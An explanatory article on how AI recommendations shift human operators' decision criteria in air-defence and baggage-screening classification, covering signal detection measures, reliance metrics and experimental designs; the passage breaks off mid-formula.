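# How AI recommendations shift an operator's decision tendencies in classification tasks

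## The classification task and the operator's habits before any advice

Many jobs in safety and security require a person to classify each object on a screen as one of two kinds. An air-defence operator labels a radar contact hostile or non-hostile, and an airport screener decides whether the X-ray image of a bag contains a threat. Automated systems, many now based on machine learning, can suggest a label for each object. This suggestion is called the recommendation, or advice, and the person who makes the final classification is called the operator.

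Before receiving any advice, some operators tend to call doubtful objects hostile, while others tend to let them pass. A stable habit of this kind, measured without advice, is the operator's decision tendency. Without knowing it, one can't tell what a recommendation changed. Advice can correct a poor habit or spoil a sound one, so a change is not necessarily a fault.

### From a dot on the screen to a label

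Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, built a simulated air-defence task that is a simple version of the operator's job. Participants watch a radar display that shows each moving object as a dot. Clicking a dot opens the object's data in a central pane, including its speed, altitude, origin, distance, direction, weapons, electronic emissions and reply to an identification request. The software draws these values from different probability distributions for hostile and non-hostile objects, so the two kinds tend to look different, but the values can't identify any single object with certainty. The participant works through a decision tree, which is a fixed sequence of thresholds on these values, and then presses either the "hostile" or the "non-hostile" button.

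Even someone who follows the tree perfectly makes some errors, labelling only 87% of the hostile objects hostile, along with 4.6% of the non-hostile ones. Time pressure adds more errors. One classification took between 9 and 15 seconds in preliminary trials, and rounds lasted two minutes. In the first experiment, each round had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. At the end of a round, the software randomly labelled any objects the participant had not reached, marking about half of them hostile.

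That last detail matters for reading the results as evidence about human judgment. Suppose an operator needs 12 seconds per object and faces 15 of them. Ten get a label from the tree and five from a coin toss. The share of hostile objects labelled hostile then falls from 87% to about 75%, and the share of non-hostile objects labelled hostile rises from 4.6% to about 20%, although the operator has not misjudged anything. Kaza and colleagues found that a model of this sort came within 0.1 of the rates they measured in 18 participants, after discarding ten others who completed less than 55% of their tasks. Much of the apparent decline under load may therefore come from unfinished work.

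The automation in this study classifies some objects itself and refers the rest to the operator without recommending a label. The mathematical model assumes that the operator infers nothing from the referral. Apart from the coin tosses, the labels on referred objects are therefore the operator's own, so the simulation reasonably represents the task before advice.

The display could introduce a recommendation at several points in this sequence. It could colour the dot before the operator clicks on it, print a suggested label in the pane beside the data, or withhold the suggestion until the operator has answered. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, uses the third option. Each participant classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and the aircraft's features partly or fully obscured. After their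 first answer, participants received a recommendation, which the experimenters attributed either to an AI or to a human analyst. They then saw a reminder of their own answer and could confirm or revise it. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation.

### Evidence and the cutoff

The standard tool for describing an operator's habits is signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists first used it to study how people detect faint tones and dim lights. In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman explain why it also applies to legible numbers, such as those on a radar display. Anyone can read the height "5 feet 6 inches" without error, but nobody can say with certainty whether it belongs to a man or a woman, because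 the two ranges of height overlap. The uncertainty lies in the categories, so perfect eyesight would not remove it. A temperature reading from a cooling system and the speed of an unknown aircraft pose the same problem.

Two kinds of object and two possible answers make four outcomes. If the object is hostile, the answer "hostile" is a hit and the answer "non-hostile" is a miss. If the object is harmless, "hostile" is a false alarm and "non-hostile" is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of hostile objects that the operator calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless objects that the operator calls hostile. These determine the other two rates, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

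The theory then assumes that the operator combines everything they notice about an object into one quantity, the strength of the evidence that it is a threat. Several weak indications can add up to stronger evidence. For example, O'Brien and Feldman used a display of four gauges, each of which separated a normal from a failing system poorly. An ideal reader of all four would separate them twice as well as with one gauge. The strength of evidence has a bell-shaped distribution for harmless objects and another for threats. The distribution for threats is higher on the scale but overlaps the first. The operator has a cutoff somewhere on this scale and calls an object a threat if its evidence exceeds the cutoff.

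Lowering the cutoff produces more hits but also more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both. To gain hits and reduce false alarms together, an operator needs the distributions to overlap less, which takes better data or more skill at reading them. This is why Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard the separation of sensitivity from the criterion as the theory's major contribution to psychology. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the operator tells threats from harmless objects, and the criterion, written c, is where the operator puts the cutoff. The hit rate and the percentage of correct answers each depend on both.

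### Calculating sensitivity and lean

Both measures come from H and F by way of a function called z. It turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1: z(p) is the point that has the share p of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. Proportions above one half give positive values, e.g. z(0.80) = 0.84, and proportions below one half give negative ones, e.g. z(0.30) = −0.52. The formulas are

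d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas for d′ and c follow from the two distributions. Suppose the harmless distribution has a mean of 0, the threat distribution has a mean of d′, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless distribution above k, so z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the share of the threat distribution above k, so z(H) = d′ − k. Then z(H) − z(F) = d′, the distance between the means, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = k − d′/2, the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the means. A cutoff at the midpoint gives c = 0 and favours neither answer. The operator says "threat" readily when c is negative (a liberal criterion) and reluctantly when c is positive (a conservative criterion).

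A hypothetical operator, A, calls 80% of hostile objects and 30% of harmless objects hostile. Then d′ = 0.84 + 0.52 ≈ 1.37 (using unrounded values), and c = −½(0.84 − 0.52) = −0.16. Operator A separates the two kinds moderately well and leans slightly towards "hostile". The cutoff is 0.52, a little below the midpoint of 0.68.

Operator B has H = 0.70 and F = 0.20. The z values are 0.52 and −0.84, so d′ is again 1.37, while c is +0.16. B distinguishes hostile from non-hostile objects as well as A does but has the opposite habit. If half of the objects are hostile, both operators are right 75% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. B's cutoff is 0.84 and A's is 0.52, so they disagree only on objects whose evidence falls between those values. A labels these objects "hostile" and B labels them "non-hostile", which happens for one object in ten.

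The better habit depends on the setting. Kaza and colleagues deduct 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. These penalties give the following totals for 100 objects.

| | Operator A (H = 0.80, F = 0.30) | Operator B (H = 0.70, F = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Criterion c | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| 50 of 100 objects hostile | 10 misses, 15 false alarms, cost 240 | 15 misses, 10 false alarms, cost 260 |
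| 10 of 100 objects hostile | 2 misses, 27 false alarms, cost 240 | 3 misses, 18 false alarms, cost 180 |

The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful in some tasks, and testing it requires operators to rate how sure they are instead of only answering yes or no. If the spreads differ, d′ changes even when only the cutoff has moved. Another problem is that an operator who raises no false alarms has F = 0, for which z is minus infinity. This happens easily when each person classifies only a handful of objects. A common remedy is to add half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one trial to each total, before calculating the rates.

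### Where the lean comes from

Training is the most visible source of an operator's response bias, because an operator who learns a rule also learns its bias. The air-defence decision tree has a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, which give d′ = 2.81 and c = +0.28, so a participant who followed it exactly would appear somewhat conservative. In radiology, training has been used to set the criterion deliberately. After it became clear that radiologists read the same X-ray differently partly because their cutoffs differed, they were instructed to go through all images with a liberal criterion first, then re-examine the positive ones with a conservative criterion.

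The cost of each error should also move the cutoff, and for an operator who wants to keep the total cost down the theory gives the exact place. With 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm, the operator should say "hostile" as soon as the probability of a threat reaches 8/(8 + 12), or 40%. If correct answers cost nothing, the threshold that Kaza and colleagues use for their simulated operator becomes, in terms of c,

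best c = (1/d′) × ln[(cost of a false alarm × share of harmless objects) / (cost of a miss × share of threats)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an operator with the sensitivity of A and B, the best c is −0.30 if half the objects are hostile and +0.72 if one in five is. Real people move in the right direction. In the experiment behind *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, the average criterion was −0.13 when the instructions stressed finding targets and 0.73 when they stressed avoiding false alarms, while sensitivity stayed about the same. The individual shifts ran from 0.23 to 1.54, however, so one and the same instruction had almost seven times the effect on some participants that it had on others. (The human participants in the air-defence study did not know the costs at all, which therefore cannot explain their labels.)

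The prevalence of threats strongly affects operators' decisions, and in airports threats are very rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in baggage checks, as in cancer screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, and notes that trained radiologists and transportation security officers are also affected by low prevalence. A more conservative criterion, meaning a higher cutoff for calling something a target, accounts for at least part of this effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray search, reports that hits and false alarms both fall when targets become rare, as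 a higher cutoff would produce.

The eye-movement studies show that searchers also look at fewer items in each image when targets are rare, so they can miss a target because they never looked at it. This probably matters less when the operator has already selected an object and opened its data, so findings from baggage screening do not carry over directly to radar contacts. An experiment in which half the objects are threats may also make participants more ready to call an object a threat than they would be at work.

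Recent outcomes can also shift an operator's cutoff without the operator noticing. *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?* (Layher, Dixit and Miller, 2020) describes an experiment by Han and Dobbins in which the researchers covertly rewarded one type of error, and participants drifted towards whichever answer produced it. Feedback outside the laboratory is often lopsided too. A baggage screener learns of a false alarm as soon as a colleague has opened the bag, but may never learn of a miss. This probably makes screeners more conservative about flagging bags, whatever their instructions.

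The remaining factor is personal caution. Kantner and Lindsay (2012), in *Response bias in recognition memory as a cognitive trait*, gave 41 students two memory tests ten minutes apart, in which they had to say whether a word had appeared on an earlier list. The group was close to neutral on average, but individual criteria ran from −1.01 to 1.10. A student's criterion on one test correlated with their criterion on the other at 0.67, nearly as high as the correlation between two halves of a single test (0.73 on average). A second experiment with a week between the tests gave almost the same figure. This is good evidence that a person's bias is stable across repeated decisions of the same type. However, the students were judging words with nothing at stake, and their bias showed no relation to how they answered general-knowledge questions, so the results don't justify assuming that a person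 is equally cautious in everything they do.

How readily people change their criterion also seems to be a personal trait. Layher and colleagues tested people repeatedly, in one experiment on ten days over six weeks, and told them each time when a liberal or a conservative criterion would work better. On average, people shifted less than they should have. Some shifted about as much as they should have and others hardly at all, and each person shifted by a similar amount on memory tests and visual detection tests. Neither personality nor motivation explained the differences between people. Those who barely shifted could still set a very strict cutoff for saying that they were highly confident, so Layher and colleagues thought they were able to shift further but unwilling to. Two operators with the same initial bias may therefore respond quite differently to anything that could change it, including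 advice.

### One decision or many

A recommendation can change a single label without changing the operator's habit. Suppose Operator A opens a contact whose evidence stands at 0.40, just short of A's cutoff of 0.52, and would call it non-hostile. The system suggests "hostile", and A goes along. That may be reasonable, since a recommendation from a decent system is also evidence. O'Brien and Feldman added an automated adviser of varying quality to their four gauges, and their results ruled out the possibility that people used only the gauges or only the adviser. Following the recommendation may also be a mistake, which experimenters count as automation bias. They count refusing advice that would have helped as algorithm aversion. Whether or not A was right to follow the recommendation, the next contact may arrive without one, and A may judge it by the old cutoff of 0.52. A's habit is then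 unchanged, even if A applies a different cutoff whenever a suggestion is on the screen (a contingent criterion).

Advice can also change the habit. Suppose that after some weeks with a system that often recommends "hostile", A's cutoff for contacts without any recommendation has fallen from 0.52 to 0.20. The hit rate on those contacts rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and the false-alarm rate from 0.30 to 0.42. Sensitivity is still 1.37, but c has gone from −0.16 to −0.48. A is now more likely to label any doubtful object "hostile", including objects that the system never assessed. This is an improvement if misses do serious harm and threats are common, but not if most contacts are airliners. The number of hostile labels in a session with advice cannot show whether A's own cutoff has changed, because a system that often recommends "hostile" raises that number either way. Comparing the contacts that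 A classifies alone before and after the weeks with the system can reveal the change.

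## How a shift is measured

An experimenter can compare the decisions operators make alone before and after they work with a system, but these decisions also change for reasons other than the system's advice. Operators get quicker with practice and tire towards the end of a session. They form an impression of how common threats are, and sometimes change their minds about an object just because they look at it again. To attribute a change to the advice, the experimenter therefore needs to know what the same people, or similar people, would have done without it.

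### Finding a fair comparison

In the most direct experiment, each operator classifies a block of objects without recommendations and then a block with them. Each operator serves as their own baseline, which helps because decision tendencies differ so much between people. But the measured shift also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the blocks, such as practice or fatigue. A second group that completes both blocks without recommendations helps separate these effects. Suppose the first group's average criterion falls by 0.24, from −0.16 to −0.40, and the second group's falls by 0.10, from −0.15 to −0.25. Practice or fatigue then probably explains 0.10 of the first group's change, and the recommendations explain the remaining 0.14.

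Having every operator complete both an aided and an unaided block, with half starting on the aided one, takes fewer operators than using two separate groups, but habits picked up in the aided block may carry over into the unaided one. Researchers who want to know whether advice changes how operators decide without it are interested in this carry-over, and can measure it by giving every operator a final unaided block.

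Using the same objects in both blocks removes differences in difficulty, but people may remember their earlier answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on people who received AI recommendations. In two of these, endoscopists had diagnosed 504 lesions on video without diagnostic advice and then again with it, at least two weeks later. With so many videos and such a long gap, few of them can have remembered many of their answers. But people sometimes change their answers even without advice, and in this design those changes look the same as changes the AI caused.

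If participants are randomly assigned to work with or without recommendations, practice and fatigue should affect both groups alike, and nobody has to see an object twice. This design needs many more participants, though, because the average criterion of two small groups can easily differ by 0.2 by chance. It also doesn't let the experimenter observe a changed decision, since people in the aided group never answer without advice. In four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues therefore had to infer how often people accepted the advice. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the system about an object and only 25% of the aided group do, the advice seems to have changed the answers of 15 out of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, or 37.5%. This is a net figure, so it would be the same if, out of every 100 people, the advice led 20 to switch to agreeing with the system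 and five to switch to disagreeing. Where the aided group agreed with the system less often than the unaided group, Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero.

An experimenter can also show the recommendation in a random selection of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to demand cash bail from people who had been arrested. Software computed a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in those selected. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), with no significant gain in accuracy. This design is useful outside the laboratory, where the correct decision is often unknown. For example, nobody can know whether a person on whom the judge imposed bail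 would have committed a crime if released without it. The error rates with and without advice therefore cannot be calculated, but the difference between them can.

Comparing cases with and without a recommendation requires assuming that the recommendation in one case does not influence decisions in later cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more credible. It is awkward for a study of decision tendencies, because a change in a judge's habits would affect later cases. If months of recommendations made a judge stricter with everyone, decisions in both groups of cases would shift together, and the difference between the groups would not reveal the change.

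In the two-stage design, the operator answers, sees the recommendation and answers again about the same object. Researchers developed it to study how people use advice from other people, and it is now the most common design in research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used it. Four collected answers with the recommendation already on the screen, some of them alongside a two-stage experiment. The two-stage design appeals to experimenters because they can see individual decisions change within seconds, so practice and fatigue hardly affect the comparison.

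However, operators can revise answers simply because they get a second chance. To measure how often this happens, the experimenter needs a condition in which operators may revise but receive no recommendation. A no-advice control like the one in the West Point aircraft experiment can serve this purpose. Suppose operators in this condition reverse 10% of their answers. When there are only two labels, anyone who abandons an answer that the system contradicts ends up with the system's label, whatever the reason. A switch rate of 55% would then include about 10 points unrelated to the advice. The unrelated portion may be larger, because people probably reconsider most often when they are unsure about an object, which is also when they tend to disagree with the system.

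From the second case on, participants' first answers may reflect earlier recommendations, so they aren't a clean record of unaided judgment either. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant saw 60 patients with each of two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue. Participants gave a first answer before seeing the recommendation for each patient. Over the trials, first answers of dengue became more common with the dengue-heavy system and rarer with the balanced one. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, and no group worked without advice, so the size of the drift is uncertain. Comparing first and final answers misses this kind of change because both shift. Having participants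 complete a block of cases before they see any recommendations would provide a baseline unaffected by the system.

### Switches, partial moves and separate criteria

For example, an operator might classify 200 objects in a two-stage experiment. The AI's recommendation contradicts the operator's first answer on 80 of them. The recommendation is right on 60 of these, and the operator switches to it 36 times. It is wrong on the other 20, and the operator switches to it 8 times.

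The switch rate is the simplest summary of these numbers. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of switches to the system's answer divided by the number of trials with an initial disagreement, which gives 44/80, or 55%. Raees and Papangelis describe it more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Read literally, that gives 44/200, or 22%, for the same operator, so readers should check the denominators before comparing switch rates from two papers.

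Switching is all or nothing, and advice can also change how sure an operator is without changing the label. If operators give a number, such as the probability that a contact is hostile, the experimenter can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

An operator who starts at 30%, sees a recommendation of 80% and settles on 45% has moved 15 of the 50 points towards the recommendation, a weight of 0.30. The label is still "non-hostile", so a count of switches would record no effect. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The ratio is undefined if the first answer equals the advice and erratic if the two are close. Someone who goes from 78% to 83% after a recommendation of 80% gets a weight of 2.5, and a few such trials can dominate an average. If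 operators give only labels, each initial disagreement has a weight of either 0 or 1, so the average weight is the switch rate.

Neither measure shows whether the operator has become readier to say "hostile". If all 80 contradicting recommendations said "hostile", the 44 switches would add 44 hostile labels to the operator's total. If 40 said "hostile" and 40 "non-hostile", and the operator accepted 22 of each, the total would not change at all. To see the direction, the experimenter can calculate the criterion separately by the advice received. This means working out the hit rate and false-alarm rate for the objects that the system labels "hostile", doing the same for those it labels "non-hostile", and computing c for each set:

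| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a "hostile" recommendation | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.38 | −0.59 |
| After a "non-hostile" recommendation | 0.66 | 0.17 | 1.37 | +0.27 |

This hypothetical operator distinguishes hostile from harmless objects equally well in both sets, but the criterion differs by 0.86 between them. The method doesn't require the operator to answer before seeing the recommendation, so it also works when the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

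It can mislead, though, because an object that the system calls hostile will often look hostile to the operator as well. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate may therefore both be higher in the first row even if the operator never sees a recommendation. To correct for this, researchers can sort the decisions of unaided operators in the same way, since the software can label every object whether or not anyone sees the label, as it did in the Wisconsin trial. The effect of advice is the gap with advice minus the gap without it.

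### When the operator and the system already agree

The recommendation matched the operator's first answer on the other 120 objects in the two-stage example. This calculation assumes that both were right on 100 of these and wrong on 20, and that the operator kept all 120 answers. The system is then right on 160 of the 200 objects, and the operator is right on 120 at first and 148 at the end.

These agreements can greatly exaggerate how much an operator depends on the system. The final answer matches the recommendation on 164 of 200 objects, or 82%, but on 120 of those the operator's answer already matched before they saw any advice. The Wisconsin judge is a real example. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, but showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points, so most of the agreement would have been there anyway.

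Splitting the trials by whether the advice was right does not solve the problem. The operator in the example ends up with the system's answer on 85% of the objects where the system is right and on 70% (28 of 40) of those where it is wrong. The second figure overstates automation bias, because the operator had already given the system's wrong answer on 20 of those 28 objects before seeing any recommendation. Raees and Papangelis show the same problem in the literature. Ten of their 22 studies use an older way of scoring, which counts a trial as over-reliance when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, although the operator would have made the same mistake alone.

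Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude trials in which the system agrees with the operator's initial answer. They argue that if the operator keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the system or on their own judgment. If the operator changes it, it is doubtful that the change reflects reliance. Agreement may still have an effect, such as making the operator more confident, but the labels don't record it. Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios for the remaining trials.

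- Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of trials with a wrong first answer and right advice on which the operator accepts the advice.
- Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of trials with a right first answer and wrong advice on which the operator keeps the first answer.

The operator in the example scores 0.60 on both:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the advice | (120 + 44) / 200 | 82% |
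| Matches when the advice is right | (100 + 36) / 160 | 85% |
| Matches when the advice is wrong | (20 + 8) / 40 | 70% |
| Switch rate | 44 / 80 | 55% |
| Correct final answers after an initial disagreement | (36 + 12) / 80 | 60% |
| RAIR | 36 / 60 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 12 / 20 | 0.60 |

Perfect discrimination gives 1 on both ratios. An operator who always follows the system has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never does has the reverse. An operator who picks the final answer at random from two labels scores about 0.50 on each. For three labels, von Felten and colleagues put the chance level at 0.33.

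Their results also show why a researcher should measure more than these ratios. Participants had an average RAIR of only 0.12 with the dengue-heavy system, against 0.55 with the balanced one, and a higher RSR (0.75 against 0.58). By these ratios, they mostly resisted the biased system, yet this was the condition in which their first answers drifted towards dengue. People can apparently reject many recommendations and still absorb the pattern in them.

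### Accepting advice as a detection task

An operator who faces contradicting advice has to decide whether it is right, and this can be treated as a detection problem in its own right. Berger and colleagues do so. A hit now means accepting right advice, a false alarm means accepting wrong advice, and only trials with an initial disagreement count. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion stay the same. In the example, the operator accepts 36 of 60 right recommendations (60%) and 8 of 20 wrong ones (40%), so

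d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.40) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.51 (using unrounded values)

c = −½[z(0.60) + z(0.40)] = −½(0.25 − 0.25) = 0

This d′ measures how well the operator separates right from wrong advice, and 0.51 is poor. The criterion measures how readily they accept advice, whatever its quality. A negative value means they tend to accept, a positive value means they tend to refuse, and zero is neutral. The criterion doesn't measure a lean towards "hostile", because an operator who readily accepts contradicting advice can end up calling more objects hostile, fewer, or the same number, depending on what the system recommends. When there are two labels, the two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues contain the same information as d′ and the criterion, because RAIR is the acceptance rate for right advice and RSR is one minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

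Across the ten datasets, people accepted right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Using these averages in the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means weak discrimination and a strong tendency to refuse advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate poorly and also take too little advice. However, the 34% is an average over quite different kinds of evidence, including endoscopists who gave their "first" answer at least two weeks earlier and groups for which acceptance had to be inferred by comparing different people.

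A neutral criterion may also be a poor one. In the example, the system is right on 60 of the 80 disagreements, so an operator who accepted every recommendation would get 60 right. By accepting some and refusing others, the operator gets only 48 right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is (1/0.51) × ln(20/60) ≈ −2.2, which means accepting nearly every recommendation. Selective acceptance would be worthwhile only if the operator were much better at spotting wrong advice. Berger and colleagues point out that a person who is more accurate than the system should instead be reluctant to switch.

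An operator can show a positive d′ without evaluating the advice. People are usually less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so an operator who accepts advice whenever they feel unsure will accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Asking for a confidence rating with the first answer helps, because the experimenter can then compare how often the operator accepts right and wrong advice at the same level of confidence.

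### Eight errors, several percentages

The operator switched from a right answer to a wrong one 8 times. That is 4% of all 200 trials and 20% of the 40 trials with wrong advice. But the operator's first answer was already wrong on half of those 40, so the switch was possible on only 20 trials, and the operator made it on 40% of them.

An airport that wants to know how many extra mistakes a system will cause needs the 4% of all decisions, and should compare it with the 18% (36 decisions) in which the same advice corrected a mistake. Someone who wants to know how susceptible an operator is to bad advice needs the 40%. A reader who sees only the 4% will think the operator is almost immune to bad advice, while one who sees only the 40% will think the opposite. If engineers improved the system so that it wrongly contradicted the operator on only 10 objects, an equally susceptible operator would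 make 4 such errors instead of 8, and the share of all trials would fall from 4% to 2%. This share can likewise differ between studies because the systems differ in accuracy or the operators differ in skill, even when the operators are equally susceptible.

The denominator is often small because good systems seldom make mistakes, so some experimenters show participants more of them. Von Felten and colleagues followed a procedure of Schemmer and colleagues and drew 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each of their systems. The balanced system was right 82% of the time on test data, but only 50% of the predictions participants saw were right. Showing more mistakes gives a much better estimate of how people respond to wrong advice. But people who notice so many mistakes may become warier than they would be with the real system, so the measured rates may not apply to it.

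### Small counts and sorted groups

The operator's acceptance rate for wrong advice is based on only 20 of the 200 trials, so the 95% confidence interval around 40% is wide, from about 22% to 61%. For right advice, which has 60 trials, the interval is 47% to 71%. The interval for the resulting d′ is about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero, so the experimenter cannot rule out that this operator is unable to tell right advice from wrong.

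Ten objects per person are far too few to measure an individual's shift. In the same proportions, each person would meet four contradictions, three right and one wrong. For someone who accepts all three right recommendations, d′ (with the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1) is 1.82 if they refuse the wrong one and 0.48 if they accept it, so a single decision determines whether they appear discerning or poor. Averages over many people are much more reliable, and the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. A study of that size can establish that advice shifts a group, but an experimenter needs many trials from each operator to tell which ones it shifts.

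Many researchers want to know whether advice corrects an operator's existing tendency, such as being too ready to say "threat". They measure each operator's tendency without advice, sort operators into liberal, neutral and conservative groups, and measure them again with recommendations. The liberal and conservative groups will almost always move towards the middle, even if the advice does nothing, because of regression to the mean. Some people are in the liberal group only because they happened to make a few extra "threat" responses that day, and they will look more ordinary next time.

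The correlation of 0.67 between the two tests in Kantner and Lindsay's memory experiment can be used to estimate the size of regression to the mean. With a group average close to zero, a person who scored −0.80 on the first test would be expected to score about −0.54 on the second. If recommendations had been introduced between the tests, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that they had reduced the person's liberal tendency by 0.26. Conservative participants would also seem to improve, which makes the mistake easier to make.

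Testing people in two unaided blocks removes most of the effect of regression to the mean. The experimenter sorts people by the first block and uses the second as the baseline, so most of the chance part of the extreme scores is gone before any advice appears. A control group that is sorted in the same way but never receives advice serves the same purpose. Regression affects accuracy as well as criteria. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without advice and found that advice improved accuracy in all three. The endoscopists judged 504 lesions each, so lucky guesses can't have had much influence on who went into which third. In another dataset, dermatologists diagnosed only 15 lesions each, so lucky guesses may have had a good deal of influence, and part of the gain in the lowest third could then be regression.

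### When d′ changes and the operator doesn't

When the evidence varies more among threats than among harmless objects, a change in the criterion alone changes d′. An experimenter may then report that advice reduced the operator's ability when it only made them more cautious. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested whether d′ changes in this way for professional airport screeners.

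In their first experiment, 31 screeners inspected 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. The screeners knew half of these items from their training, and the rest were new. In two blocks they were told to decide as they would at work, and in the other two to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The second instruction requires a more liberal criterion but doesn't help screeners recognise threats, so a good measure of sensitivity should not change.

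Ten screeners hardly changed how often they rejected bags, and Sterchi and colleagues excluded them. The other 21 produced these averages:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known items, normal instruction | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Known items, liberal instruction | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New items, normal instruction | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New items, liberal instruction | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

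Going by d′, the screeners got worse at their job when they became more cautious, significantly so for both kinds of item. The last column contains an alternative measure that allows for unequal spreads:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the evidence for harmless bags divided by that for bags with a threat. If the two are equal, s is 1 and d_a is the same as d′. Sterchi and colleagues set s to 0.6, based on several earlier experiments on the prevalence of threats. Neither change in d_a was significant.

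When the spreads are equal, lowering the cutoff raises z(H) and z(F) by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. When s is 0.6, z(H) rises by only 0.6 for every 1.0 that z(F) rises, so the difference shrinks. In the experiment, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.09 to 0.25, which is an increase of 0.67 in z(F). Given that increase, the hit rate for new items should rise from 0.58 to about 0.81 if the spreads are equal, or to about 0.73 if s is 0.6. The screeners' actual hit rate was 0.71. The spread is larger among threats, plausibly because some prohibited items are obvious in an X-ray image and others are very hard to make out.

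The instruction could also have lowered d′ by making screeners search the images less well, but eye tracking showed that they looked at the threat's location about equally often under both instructions. They also took longer over each image when told to be strict, which should have improved their sensitivity if it had any effect. The exclusion of ten people is a weakness, and with 21 left, a small real change in d_a could have gone undetected. In a second experiment, which did not depend on any instruction to change the criterion, 124 screeners rated their confidence in each decision. The average estimate of s was 0.54.

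If operators say "threat" more often after recommendations appear, a fall in d′ is therefore weak evidence that they have become less able to tell threats from non-threats. When there are no confidence ratings from which to estimate the spreads, Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting d_a with s = 0.5 next to d′, but they warn against treating that value as universal. When threats are very hard to detect, s is probably closer to 1, and one earlier baggage experiment found d′ moving in the opposite direction. Values from X-ray images may not hold for radar contacts, or for the separate task of telling right advice from wrong. In a new task, the safest course is to collect confidence ratings and estimate s from them.

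## How a recommendation moves the threshold on a single decision

When a decent system labels an object "hostile", the object is more likely to be a threat, so the operator needs less further evidence to agree. A "friendly" (non-hostile) label has the opposite effect. Robinson and Sorkin turned this idea into the contingent criterion model in 1985. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it as the most common account of how people use a system that gives yes-or-no answers. In the model, the system labels the object first, and the operator then judges the same object using one of two cutoffs, depending on the label. The label moves the cutoff without changing how well the operator reads the data.

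### Two cutoffs in place of one

Suppose half of all contacts are hostile, and the system labels 90% of the hostile ones and 10% of the harmless ones "hostile". Out of 100 contacts, it labels 50 "hostile", and 45 of those are. The label therefore raises the odds of a threat from even to 9 to 1. If the operator then sees a combination of speed, altitude and other data that is four times as common among harmless aircraft as among hostile ones, the odds drop to 9 to 4, and "hostile" is still the better answer. Overruling the system makes sense only if the combination is more than nine times as common among harmless aircraft.

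The next step is to find that point on the evidence scale. When the two bell curves have the same spread, an object at distance x above the midpoint favours "threat" by odds whose natural logarithm is d′ × x. These odds exactly cancel the system's 9 to 1 at x = −ln(9)/d′, which is where the operator's cutoff should be. With h for the system's hit rate, f for its false-alarm rate and c₀ for the operator's own decision tendency, the two criteria are

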